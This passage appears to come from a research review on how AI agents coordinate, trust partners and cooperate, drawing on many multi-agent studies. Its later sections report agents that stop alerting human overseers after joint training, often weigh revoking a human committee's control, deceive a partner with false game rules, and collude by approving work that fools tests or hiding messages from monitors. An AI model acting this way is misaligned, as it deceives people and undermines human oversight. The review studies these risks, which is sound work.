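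Fictitious co-play, from Strouse, McKee and colleagues' *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), needs no recordings of human play. The researchers trained 32 self-play agents and kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each. They then trained a new agent with all 96 versions as frozen partners, so it had to cope with different conventions and with partners that played badly. In a study with 114 people, the new agent scored higher than agents trained through self-play or with a model of human play, and people preferred playing with it.

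Other-play changes the labels used in training, Carroll and colleagues changed the training partner, and fictitious co-play adds a variety of partners, but none of these remedies works everywhere. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gives results for six kitchens in Overcooked V2, a version designed to make cross-play harder. Averaged over the six, self-play agents score 171 with their own partners and −17 in cross-play (the game deducts points for mistakes). Other-play agents score 142 and 15, and fictitious co-play agents score 58 and 16.

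A high cross-play score can also be misleading if all the agents come from the same training method. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues tested agents whose training strongly encouraged varied play. The agents averaged 24.4 with agents from other runs of the same method, almost as high as with their own partners, but only 11.6 with bots trained on records of human games. The separate runs had arrived at the same conventions, which differ from those people use.

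Training with one team can make an agent worse at working with new partners. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), agents trained with MAPPO, a standard method, scored 18.5 points with their own team in one Overcooked kitchen but 3.0 with ten new partners, which was 9.8 points lower than the initial agent's score with new partners. The trained agents spent 28% of their time colliding with or blocking their new partners. Agents trained with an automatically discovered learning rule scored 2.8 points with their own team but 10.0 with new partners, so choosing the training method by own-team score would have produced the worse partner.

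Trained agents don't always develop private conventions. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) compares driving agents from five independent training runs and finds that they do about as well with one another as with copies of themselves. This is probably because road layouts limit many of the choices that are left open to agents in a kitchen.

### What a shared language settles

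Language models start with far more in common than these game agents do. Two models that have never interacted both interpret "approved" the same way, and an agent can query its partner about what a silence means. But a shared language doesn't prevent every misunderstanding, and models can be too confident that it does.

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a game called Cat & Dog. One player sees an animal and the other has to guess which it is. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses them 10. The first player can signal with a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that its partner can see the animal. The pair earns 1 point if the first player ends the game, and 0.5 if the second declines to guess.

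The light is enough if both players agree on which animal "on" stands for. Strangers who agree only half the time average 0 points if they rely on the light, while removing the wall guarantees 5 points. Relying on the light is better only if the players are more than 75% likely to agree.

Off-the-shelf models mostly relied on the light, and mixed pairs scored well below 5. Gemini 3 Pro always used "on" for cat, which worked when its partner was a copy of itself, but GPT-5.2 treated "on" as the natural signal for dog. Some models turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so the signal carried no information. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. It removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise always turned on the light.

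Wording affected the models' choices even when the rewards stayed the same. Several models relied on alphabetical order, matching cat with the first option because it comes before dog. The same rule gives the opposite match in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models a short set of principles that told them to avoid any signal that an equally good alternative could replace. With these principles, the models consistently removed the wall. Across nine small games, the principles reduced failures in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. They also made the models too cautious in games where players could have agreed on a convention during play.

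Conversation doesn't always reveal a mismatch either. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, asked 32 off-the-shelf models to solve small mazes, first alone and then with a copy of themselves. In pairs, each agent saw a map with about half the squares hidden, and both had to agree on every move. Nearly all did worse in pairs. In one failure, an agent gave positions as row then column while its partner read them as column then row. The mistake wasn't obvious because the start and the goal were at (1,1) and (5,5), which mean the same in both systems.

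Pairing different models caused further problems. Each pair's score was the share of the distance to the goal that it covered. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1-mini together scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. o3 explained its coordinates and symbols when it spoke first, but partly copied its partner's looser style when it spoke second. A single opening message from o3 also greatly improved the results of two weaker models that then finished the maze on their own. An agreed opening routine may therefore be a simple way to help unfamiliar agents work together.

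Mixed teams of language models don't fail as badly as mixed teams of game agents. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested language models on a text-based version of Hanabi. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3, and teams that combined the two scored in between. The models presumably drew on similar human ideas about what a hint means.

The clearest success so far comes from models that write programs to play a game. Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents the rules and two hours to write, test and revise a player. They told each agent that its program would have to cooperate with programs written independently, but let it test the program only with copies of that program. In Overcooked V2, programs from separate runs of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 176 points together, compared with 185 for a program paired with itself. Programs by different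 models also worked well together.

The models may have already known the games, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six kitchens, and the programs also worked well together in two new ones. The objective also mattered. When the researchers asked for programs that would score highest when paired with a copy of themselves, more capable models produced programs with a larger gap between self-play and cross-play scores. These models used their extra ability to develop more specialised conventions. Joint training sets the same kind of objective, since it rewards a team only for what it achieves together.

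Hayler and colleagues had found that programs written by older models in a single attempt coordinated poorly. The difference probably comes from both better models and the chance to revise. But writing a program in advance is in one respect easier than working with a partner message by message, because the model can consider how different partners might behave before it has to act. In Cat & Dog, where models chose each action directly, newer models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

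Conventions can also be taught in plain language. One Hanabi bot follows rules that human players have written down, and scores 21.1 with a copy of itself. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 14.9 when paired with this bot, and 20.3 when Chirra and colleagues gave Claude a description of the rules. The best of the older methods scored 5.6.

### Sharing confidence with a stranger

An agent also has to know how much weight to give a new partner's answer. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) studies what agents should send when they can't share everything they know. In one model problem, two agents take turns and each adds one new fact. Suppose the first reports that it is 70% sure the answer is yes. The second combines this with its own fact and reports 55%. The first then adds another fact and reports 45%, so they correctly end on no. If they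 could send only their preferred answers, the messages would be yes, yes and yes, because a partner can't tell from "yes" how close the decision was. With the numbers in this example, yes-or-no messages lead to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time. In Davidson and colleagues' maze task, off-the-shelf models that stated probabilities often did no better than models that only named a move. Results improved consistently when Shi and colleagues corrected the stated probabilities using earlier outcomes. But a correction that fits one model's overconfidence may not fit another's, so a new partner may need its own correction.

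Agents can also learn about a partner by trying it out, but current models do little of this. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, models chose which peer to consult, and the relevant information moved to a random peer in each round. The models still tended to return to the same peer.

### When new habits replace ordinary language

The language models discussed so far kept their original weights. Training models together could remove some of the common ground they started with. The reward usually depends on the result, not on whether an outsider could follow the messages, and a penalty for tokens favours abbreviations that only the team understands. Park and colleagues' agents learned to write very short answers and meaningless padding, which shows that training can move a model's writing away from ordinary language. These habits came from exploiting a scorer, however, so they aren't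 evidence of a private code.

Using a single model for every role, as Zarov and colleagues do, increases the risk. Every agent picks up a new habit at the same time, so none is likely to misunderstand it, and the reward does not reflect that an unfamiliar partner would. Kimi's method uses frozen earlier versions of the model as helpers. This adds a little variety, much as fictitious co-play does by including partly trained partners, but the helpers all come from the same model.

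### Sharing a codebase

Tests on realistic work show how much room there is for training to help. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of coding agents 652 tasks based on real software projects. Each agent added a different feature to its own copy of the code. The two could message each other but could not see each other's files. The features were compatible but usually required changes to the same parts of the program. A pair succeeded only if its changes could be merged and the merged code passed the tests for both features.

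The agents had not trained together, and each worked with a copy of the same model. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that did both jobs. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved about 90% of the tasks under the same restrictions, so the tasks are reasonable.

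The agents spent up to 20% of their steps on messages. Messaging reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly improve success. The agents often agreed on who would edit which lines without agreeing on what the code should do. Pairs that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts 29% of the time, compared with 52% for the others, although better pairs may have been more likely to plan.

The researchers also examined 50 failed attempts. In 42%, an agent had clearly told its partner what it was doing, but the partner acted as if it hadn't been told. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised, and in the other 26%, communication broke down. So the agents both ignored true reports and relied on false ones, the two mistakes a use reward is meant to correct.

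Khatua and colleagues suggest that models learn to distrust claims they can't check, which is sensible with a user who may be trying to mislead them but unhelpful with a partner whose files they can't see. Rewarding more trust would make broken promises more damaging. A better solution is for agents to make their claims easier to check, for example by pasting the lines they changed into the message.

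### Tests of agents that trained together

Few tests pair jointly trained language models with unfamiliar partners. Park and colleagues showed that their teams' gains carried over to a new kind of question, but that test changed the task rather than the partner.

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* is the most direct test. Its method, SRPO, prepares each agent for a partner that behaves somewhat worse than the one it trains with. An artificial opponent takes the partner's place and tries to lower the agent's reward, but pays a penalty for straying too far from the partner's real behaviour. In effect, an agent values an uncertain reward *u* at

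−(1/τ) · ln E[exp(−τ*u*)],

where a larger τ makes it more cautious. Suppose a task pays 1 point if either agent does the work, and the work costs 0.4 points. An agent that leaves the work to a partner with a 90% chance of doing it expects 0.9 points, more than the 0.6 it would get by doing the work. With τ = 10, the cautious agent values the gamble at only 0.23, so it does the work. Caution therefore reduces free riding as well as preparing agents for unreliable partners.

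Agents that learn to free ride in training can fail with some new partners. In the cooking experiment where one agent always stood still, training produced workers and free riders. A worker and a free rider did well together, but when two free riders from different teams were paired, each waited for the other to cook.

The researchers also trained four small Qwen models to discuss mathematics problems, using either SRPO or ordinary independent training. They then paired models of different sizes and counted a problem as solved only if both models reached the right answer. SRPO scored higher than independent training in all six pairings, by 1.7 to 13.8 points. The largest gain was for the pair with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, which scored 84.8% with SRPO and 71.0% with independent training. When the partner was an untrained Llama model, SRPO raised the Qwen models' own accuracy by 1.7 to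 8.5 points.

Some of this gain seems to come from better use of a partner's answers. When exactly one agent was right after the first round, SRPO led more often to both being right at the end and less often to both being wrong. Because this measure covers the pair, it does not show whether the agents became better at accepting corrections, keeping their own right answers, or persuading their partners. The comparison is also between two training methods, so it does not measure how much performance drops under either method when an agent leaves its familiar partner.

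Joint training was far less successful in *DecArena* (Cheng, Rokhlenko and colleagues, 2026), a test of cooperation in large networks. Each agent had its own tools and could contact only its immediate neighbours. To complete a task, an agent had to find the owners of the tools it needed by passing requests through the network, then combine their results in the right order.

The researchers first trained a 4-billion-parameter model to imitate successful attempts, then used GRPO with rewards for correct answers, good collaboration and efficiency. After GRPO, the model searched more efficiently, and its efficiency score rose from 36.3% to 56.6%. But its success rate fell from 0.8% to 0.5%, and its collaboration score fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%.

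Outcome rewards provide very little training signal when success is this rare. At a success rate of 0.8%, only about 12% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain a success, and the other rewards would determine the updates in the rest. A larger untrained model succeeded 40.6% of the time by sending every request to all its neighbours. The comparison is unfair to the trained model because it is smaller, but the result shows that the tasks could be solved.

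Cheng and colleagues also tested faulty partners, using their best system, which keeps a memory of useful routes and does not change the model's weights. It succeeded 53.7% of the time with no faulty agents. When one agent deliberately sent requests to the least promising neighbour, success fell to 22.5%, and with three such agents it fell to 3.2%. In a separate test, each agent received two recommendations for where to send a request, and success fell from 53.7% to 27.2% when one was wrong.

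These falls combine two effects. A misdirected request may never reach the right agent, however good the other agents' judgement is. Agents may also trust directions they could have recognised as bad. Separating them requires recording what an agent does with correct and incorrect information.

### Testing how an agent uses a partner's output

A test of correct use can start from tasks with known answers. The solver gives a private answer before it sees any advice, so that the tester knows which cases give it something to correct or to defend. The tester then runs the same tasks under four conditions:

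1. **Familiar partner.** The solver works with the adviser it trained with.
2. **New partner.** A different model of similar accuracy gives the advice.
3. **Corrupted partner.** The familiar adviser gives the advice, but the tester replaces a known share of its answers with wrong ones.
4. **No partner.** The solver works alone.

For each condition with an adviser, the tester records *a*, the share of right corrections the solver accepts, and *k*, the share of right answers it keeps. A single acceptance rate could not distinguish a gullible solver from a discerning one, because both can accept half of the advice.

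The table compares two invented solvers, a cue-reader and a checker. Alone, the solvers and the adviser are as accurate as in the running example, with independent errors. During training, the adviser developed a habit of adding a certain phrase to its correct answers. The cue-reader accepts 90% of answers with the phrase and 10% of answers without it. The checker ignores the phrase and examines the answer, and makes the right choice in 80% of the cases that matter. In the corrupted condition, the tester makes the adviser's answer wrong on a random half of the tasks but leaves the phrase in place. All figures are percentages.

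| Condition | Adviser right | Cue-reader *a* | Cue-reader *k* | Cue-reader accuracy | Checker *a* | Checker *k* | Checker accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar partner | 70 | 90 | 90 | 83.4 | 80 | 80 | 78.8 |
| New partner | 70 | 10 | 90 | 61.0 | 80 | 80 | 78.8 |
| Corrupted partner | 35 | 90 | 47 | 51.9 | 80 | 80 | 63.4 |
| No partner | – | – | – | 60.0 | – | – | 60.0 |

Joint training would favour the cue-reader, which does better with its familiar partner. But the cue-reader ignores almost all of a new partner's corrections because they lack the phrase, and with a corrupted partner it does worse than it would alone. The checker's accuracy also falls, from 78.8% to 63.4%, when the tester corrupts the advice. Its judgement hasn't changed, but less of the advice is useful, and even an agent with perfect judgement would score only 74%. The fall in accuracy alone therefore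 can't show whether an agent has been too trusting.

A new adviser differs from the old one in both its style and its mistakes. To test the effect of style separately, another model can rewrite the familiar adviser's messages without changing the answers. A solver that relies on cues in the adviser's wording would do badly on this test too, and the wording would have to be the cause because nothing else changed. Corrupted answers should also come with plausible reasoning. If the tester changes only the final number, a solver can reject it by noticing that it doesn't match the reasoning, which is easier than finding a real mistake.

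Many agents don't give a private first answer before they read advice, so removing the partner can reveal a dependence on advice that the other conditions miss. A solver that has learned to wait for advice may do worse alone than the same model did before training. Baba and colleagues suspected a related problem when their report-writing agent had to work with one description missing.

Measuring *k* takes more tasks than measuring ordinary accuracy, because it uses only the tasks where the solver starts with the right answer and the adviser gives a wrong one. With the familiar adviser, that is 18% of tasks. If *k* is about 80%, measuring it to within 5 points takes around 250 such cases, or almost 1,400 tasks. Corrupting half the adviser's answers raises the share to 39%, which reduces the number of tasks needed to about 630.

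Parts of this test already exist. Abbasloo and Cheng measured both rates with challenges from 17 sources, and Zhou and colleagues found severe copying when both of a model's partners were wrong. The models in these studies answered questions, which made acceptance easy to recognise. In programming, a tester could put a known error into some of a reviewer's comments, then check how often the programmer's next version follows the wrong comments and how often it follows the correct ones.

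## Whether team training changes behaviour in other situations

An agent that works well with unfamiliar partners may still cooperate only when everyone has the same goal. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) defines cooperation as a willingness to make personal sacrifices for the benefit of a group. Agents that share one reward never have to make such sacrifices in training, because each receives the same reward as the team. They can learn to help without learning what to do when helping lowers their own reward.

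Zarov and colleagues tested Avalon-M1 on five games and three scenarios about human oversight, none of which it had trained on. They ran each of ten checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training, from step 50 to step 200) through these tests 30 times. The repeats show how much one checkpoint's behaviour varies, but all the checkpoints come from a single training run, and another run might have changed the model differently. The tests also can't show what changed before step 50, because there are no earlier results.

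### Games with individual payoffs

The public goods game, the basis of Liang and colleagues' contribution bonus, is also a common test of generosity. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) describes the usual version, in which four players each receive 20 tokens and choose how many to put in a common pool. The organiser multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among the players. If everyone gives everything, each player ends with 32 tokens, but a player who keeps everything while the other three give everything ends with 44. A player's interest conflicts with the group's in this way whenever the multiplier is more than 1 and less than the number of players.

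Avalon-M1's agents gave about half of their tokens at step 50, 81% at step 100 and 31% at step 150. Giving then recovered to 50–53% at the last three checkpoints, about where it had started. Agents at every checkpoint gave generously at first, but in 71% of games from step 150 onwards, nobody gave anything in the final round, compared with 23% at step 100. A gift in the last round can't encourage anyone to give later, so an agent looking after its own payoff would drop it first. When the game included a stage for punishing other players, contributions stayed at 94–97% throughout training.

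In a stag hunt, cooperating is risky but doesn't require a sacrifice. Each of eight players chooses stag or hare. Choosing hare always earns 4 tokens, while choosing stag earns more, but only if at least six players choose it. Everyone does best when all choose stag, and nobody then gains by switching.

The share of agents choosing stag fell from 98% at step 50 to 56% at step 200. On average, the hunt succeeded in 2.97 of three rounds at the start and 1.47 at the end. Caution can spread quickly in this game because an agent that chooses stag needs five of the other seven players to do the same. If it expects each of them to choose stag 98% of the time, it will almost certainly get enough partners, but at 56% its chance is 34%. Choosing stag is then worthwhile only if a stag is worth at least about three times as much as a hare, assuming that a failed hunt gives no reward.

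The agents' written reasoning changed in a similar way. The share that mentioned the safety of the guaranteed payoff rose from 84% to at least 96%, while openly self-interested reasoning became no more common. Agents coordinated less even though their reasoning grew from 700 to about 1,100 words each.

The other three games gave mixed results:

- **Commons.** Agents shared a stock of fish and knew how much they could catch without depleting it. At every checkpoint they asked for 1.00 to 1.06 times that amount, and the stock never collapsed.
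- **Intergroup.** Each agent could keep its tokens, give them to its own team, give them to a pool for both teams or spend them against the other team. The share spent against the other team fell from 56% to about 2%, then rose to between 10 and 12%. Agents mostly kept the tokens they saved, and the pool for both teams never received more than 1%.
- **Self-sacrifice.** Eight crew members had too little air, and two had to leave and die so that the other six could survive. Unnecessary deaths fell from 0.73 to 0.20 per run. At step 200, however, the crew ran out of air in two of the 30 runs, because most of the agents chosen by lottery refused to go and nobody replaced them. This had not happened in the previous 270 runs.

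The two disasters are weak evidence of a change. If they fell at random among 300 runs, both would come from the same checkpoint about 10% of the time.

Zarov and colleagues conclude that training made cooperation more conditional. Agents kept cooperating when the rules enforced it or when it benefited them within the game, and cooperated less when they had to rely on trust. This fits the stag hunt well but the public goods game less well, because giving in that game fell from its peak at step 100 but ended no lower than at step 50. The games provide little evidence that a shared reward makes a model generous in general.

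### Refusing to do harm without reporting it

In the oversight scenarios, agents could take part in something harmful, refuse, or refuse and also tell a human. They almost always refused, but they told a human less often as training went on.

In the takeover scenario, agents could revoke a human committee's control. None of the 2,400 agents did so, although at every checkpoint at least 88% considered it. At step 50, every run included at least one report to an independent inspector-general. From step 100 onwards, at most 7% of runs included such a report or an appeal to the committee.

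In the whistleblowing scenario, engineers had to decide whether to sign a doctored safety report. At least 99% refused at every checkpoint. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to 36–38% around step 170, returned to 68% at step 190, and was 53% at step 200. The difference between the first and last checkpoints was not statistically significant.

The cyberattack scenario recreates an incident from July 2026, in which isolated agents coordinated on an improvised message board and none alerted a human. In the scenario, other agents pressed the tested agents to help attack a model hosting service so they could get credit for tasks they had not solved. None of the tested agents joined in. An agent alerted the evaluations team in 77% of runs at step 50, 20% at step 100, and at most 3% from step 150 onwards.

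Up to step 180, agents still mentioned raising the alarm in their reasoning in at least 97% of cyberattack runs, but at step 200 they did so in only 70%. This drop is hard to interpret because the researchers had to change the model that played the attackers from step 186 onwards. That change can't explain the fall in actual reports, which came earlier.

An agent that refuses to take part prevents only the harm it might do itself. Someone else can still sign the safety report, and the attackers can still find other helpers, so human overseers need to know what is happening.

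Zarov and colleagues call this pattern insularity. They suggest that it arose because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the organisation, but say that their experiments do not isolate the cause. The training deadline is another possible cause, because sending messages that didn't raise the score used up time. The agents' reasoning also became more clipped during training, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the same time pressure. A model trained to work alone under a deadline might also report less.

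The lack of a reward also doesn't explain why reports to the regulator recovered between steps 170 and 190, because training still did not reward them.

Finding the cause would require training a comparison model from the same starting point, on the same tasks and for the same number of steps, but without the collective reward. The model could work alone or in teams where each agent earns its own reward. If its reporting fell just as much, the collective reward would probably not be the cause. Thirty runs per checkpoint would be enough to detect differences as large as those in the takeover scenario.

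The researchers plan to try rewarding external reports. If every report earned a reward, agents could earn it with false alarms, which is the same weakness a participation bonus has. As with a use reward, the trainer would need cases where a report is right and cases where it is wrong.

### Training models on conflicts of interest

Other researchers train models directly on social dilemmas, which are situations where individual interests conflict. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. One was the prisoner's dilemma, in which players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns 0. Another game was a negotiation over several kinds of item.

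The third game, Trust-and-Split, also involves conversation. Two agents divide 10 coins in each round. Each agent privately receives rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The agents exchange messages and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than 10 in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

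If the agent with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other agent earns 100 points, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both ask for everything, each gets five coins, which are worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, so the average falls to 27.5.

Ordinary reinforcement learning led models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families to play greedily in all three games when each agent trained on its own points. In Trust-and-Split, agents told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

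Some agents also learned to deceive. A small Qwen model, trained against a frozen copy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, began to earn more at its partner's expense after about 50 updates. Among other tricks, it claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and the larger model accepted this. GPT-5 nano accepted the same claim in a single training run. Both deceived models were from 2025 and set to reason only briefly, so stronger models might be harder to fool.

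Rewarding each agent for the sum of both agents' points, which is a shared reward, produced excellent partners that greedy agents could exploit. The table shows average points per round in Trust-and-Split, including results for a third method called Advantage Alignment:

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
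| Shared reward | Shared reward | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Shared reward | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Shared reward | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A shared reward gives an agent no reason to protect itself, because points that its partner takes still count towards its reward. This is harmless within a team, but it hurts the agent in a market where some agents have other goals.

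Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed the third method for small networks, and Piche and colleagues adapted it to language models. It is a form of opponent shaping, which means that an agent takes account of how its actions change what its partner does. In round *t*, the agent trains on

A_own(t) + βγ · A_partner(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A_own(k),

where the sum runs over the earlier rounds *k*, A_own and A_partner are the two agents' advantages, γ is the discount and β sets the strength of the added term. The sum measures how well the agent has been doing lately. If it has done well, training favours actions that help its partner. If it has done badly, training favours actions that hurt its partner.

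Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.9 and there has been one earlier round. Leaving the coins to the partner has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the partner. If the agent's advantage in the earlier round was +2, the added term is 0.9 × 2 × 1.8 = 3.24. Adding this to the agent's −1 gives 2.24, so the agent becomes more likely to leave the coins. If the earlier advantage was −2, the total is −4.24 and the agent becomes less likely to leave them. This resembles tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move.

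In the table, Advantage Alignment agents earn less with each other than agents trained on a shared reward do, but they lose far less to greedy agents. Suppose a developer must choose between a greedy agent and an Advantage Alignment agent, and expects its partners to be a mix of the two. With these scores, the Advantage Alignment agent earns more on average if at least about 10% of partners are also Advantage Alignment agents.

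When the researchers trained a new agent to earn as much as it could with a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. However, Advantage Alignment agents are not purely generous. They exploited partners trained on a shared reward, earning 44.9 points to the partners' 37.1.

The method is also not yet reliable. Two of the eight Trust-and-Split runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with another model, Olmo3 7B, broke down when the researchers reused the settings they had chosen for Qwen. Training requires access to the partner's rewards, which a competing company would be unlikely to share. The language-model tests had only two players, although *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) extends the formula to more players by adding up the advantages of all the other agents.

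Agents may not always need a special training term to learn to cooperate. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents with a diverse set of partners and found that ordinary reinforcement learning could lead to cooperation. The agents learned to work out during play what kind of partner they faced and respond accordingly. But when Piche and colleagues removed the special term from their training and kept earlier versions of the agent as partners, every run ended in greedy play. Older copies of one agent are probably too similar to teach it to respond differently to different partners.

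### Changing the rules and not the agents

A rival view is that system designers should set the rules of interaction so that cooperating benefits each agent, whatever its goals. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde argues that an open platform can't assume every company has trained its agents to be considerate. Considerate agents may also do worse than selfish ones, as the agents trained on a shared reward did in Trust-and-Split.

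Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared four kinds of rule, which they call cooperation mechanisms. They used the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and two others. In the trust game, one player invests and the other can keep the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. Their version of the prisoner's dilemma pays 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. It shows how each mechanism works:

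- **Repetition.** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time. Cooperating throughout is worth 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points on average. Defecting once, against a partner that then defects forever, is worth 3 + 4 = 7.
- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each round but can see how those partners behaved before, as buyers do with a seller's reviews.
- **Mediation.** Players can let a third party choose for them. A good mediator cooperates if everyone has delegated and defects otherwise, so a player that stays out gets 1 point and not 2.
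- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on their actions. If every defector must pay the other player 2 points, cooperating always earns 2 and defecting always earns 1.

The researchers prove that each mechanism can sustain any outcome that all the players prefer to an equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, another round must be likely enough, and the proof for reputation also requires a detailed history of past partners. The theorem does not guarantee that players will reach the better outcome, because everyone defecting is still an equilibrium.

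The researchers tested six models from 2024 and 2025 and told each to maximise its own points. Without a mechanism, all the recent models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. This result shows how the models behave when given a selfish goal, and they might behave differently without one.

The table gives average scores on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. The last column gives the score after a simulation of 1,000 steps, in which the models that earned more became more common:

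| Rule | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' full history | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own actions only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation may have worked best because they are easy to understand. Once the players agree on a good contract, each can see that it does better by cooperating. With reputation, a model has to interpret a history and guess what it means for the next round, and giving the models more history made them cooperate less. These results depend on how the researchers set up each mechanism. For example, the models proposed their own contracts and mediators and then voted on them, so one well-designed proposal could help everyone.

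Selection made cooperation more common under repetition, mediation and contracts. Without any of these mechanisms, it removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. The result for repetition seems to conflict with that of Piche and colleagues, whose agents became greedy even though they played repeated games. The results probably differ because the simulation selected from six trained models, some of which already rewarded cooperative partners. Ordinary reinforcement learning started with one model and adjusted it as though its partner's behaviour were fixed, so the model had little chance to learn that generosity now could bring cooperation later.

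Rules and training can therefore work together. A repeated game makes cooperation worthwhile, and Advantage Alignment helps an agent learn to benefit from cooperating. Avalon-M1's results also support enforcement, since its agents kept giving almost everything when the public goods game allowed punishment.

CoopEval assumes a trustworthy mediator and contracts that nobody can break. A single company could provide these more easily than agents meeting on the open internet. CoopEval's mechanisms also serve only the players. A contract could reward agents for keeping a promise or for hiding a problem from a human overseer, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same tools could support collusion.

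## Collusion and shared cheating among agents

Agents that can reach an agreement and keep it can use the same skills to finish a task or to cheat a third party. The two cases differ in whose interests the agreement serves.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, distinguish three ways in which groups of agents fail:

- **Miscoordination:** agents with the same goal fail to act together, like two drivers who both want to avoid a crash but follow different rules of the road.
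- **Conflict:** agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that they could have improved for at least one of them without making any other worse off. Overfishing a shared lake is an example.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate when people do not want them to, usually in secret and at someone else's expense, as when firms agree to keep prices high.

Under this definition, agents that share a single reward can also collude. If a programmer and a reviewer both earn a reward when code passes its tests, both gain when the reviewer approves code that merely fools the tests. Collusion may not need messages or clear intention. German petrol stations began widely adopting pricing algorithms in 2017, and adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. Hammond and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had adapted to collude. Language models may also be able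 to hide messages from the people who monitor them, so an innocent-looking conversation does not rule out collusion.

### Rewards for a partner's approval

Suppose two agents each do a task and then review each other's work, and each earns 1 point when its partner accepts its work. Careful work is right 90% of the time but takes effort worth 0.2 points, while careless work is right 40% of the time and takes no effort. If both agents work carefully and accept only right answers, each averages 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points. They score higher if both work carelessly and approve everything, because each then gets 1 point whether or not its work is right.

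In a single exchange, an agent gains nothing by approving its partner's work, because the point goes to the partner. Joint training can link the two rewards. If the trainer adds up both agents' points and applies the total to everything they wrote, this reinforces every approval. Agents that meet repeatedly can also approve each other's work in return.

An outside check changes the calculation. Suppose a checker tests a random share *q* of the accepted work, and each error it finds costs both the author and the reviewer a penalty F. If a share *e* of the work is wrong, an agent in a pair that approves everything loses 2*eq*F on average, half for its own errors and half for its partner's. With a penalty of 5 points, and reviews that are accurate and cost no effort, each agent earns:

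| What both agents do | No checks | 6% checked | 20% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work carelessly and approve everything | 1.00 | 0.64 | −0.20 |
| Work carefully and approve everything | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Work carefully and review honestly | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Checking 6% of the work is enough to make careful work worthwhile, but the agents still do best by approving everything. With honest review, each agent loses *e* points from rejected work but avoids 2*eq*F in penalties, so its score rises when *q*F is greater than ½. With a penalty of 5, the checker must test more than 10% of the accepted work. A larger penalty would allow fewer checks, but training would be noisier because it would depend on rare, large losses.

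Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, trained agents together using only their judgements of one another. One agent proposes a solution, another looks for flaws in it, and a third scores the solution from 1 to 3 after reading the criticism. To guard against mutual approval, the method gives the solver and critic opposing interests. The solver earns (score − 1)/2 and the critic earns the rest of the point, so the critic gains nothing by praising bad work. The scorer earns the same whatever score it gives, and loses a point only if the program cannot read its score.

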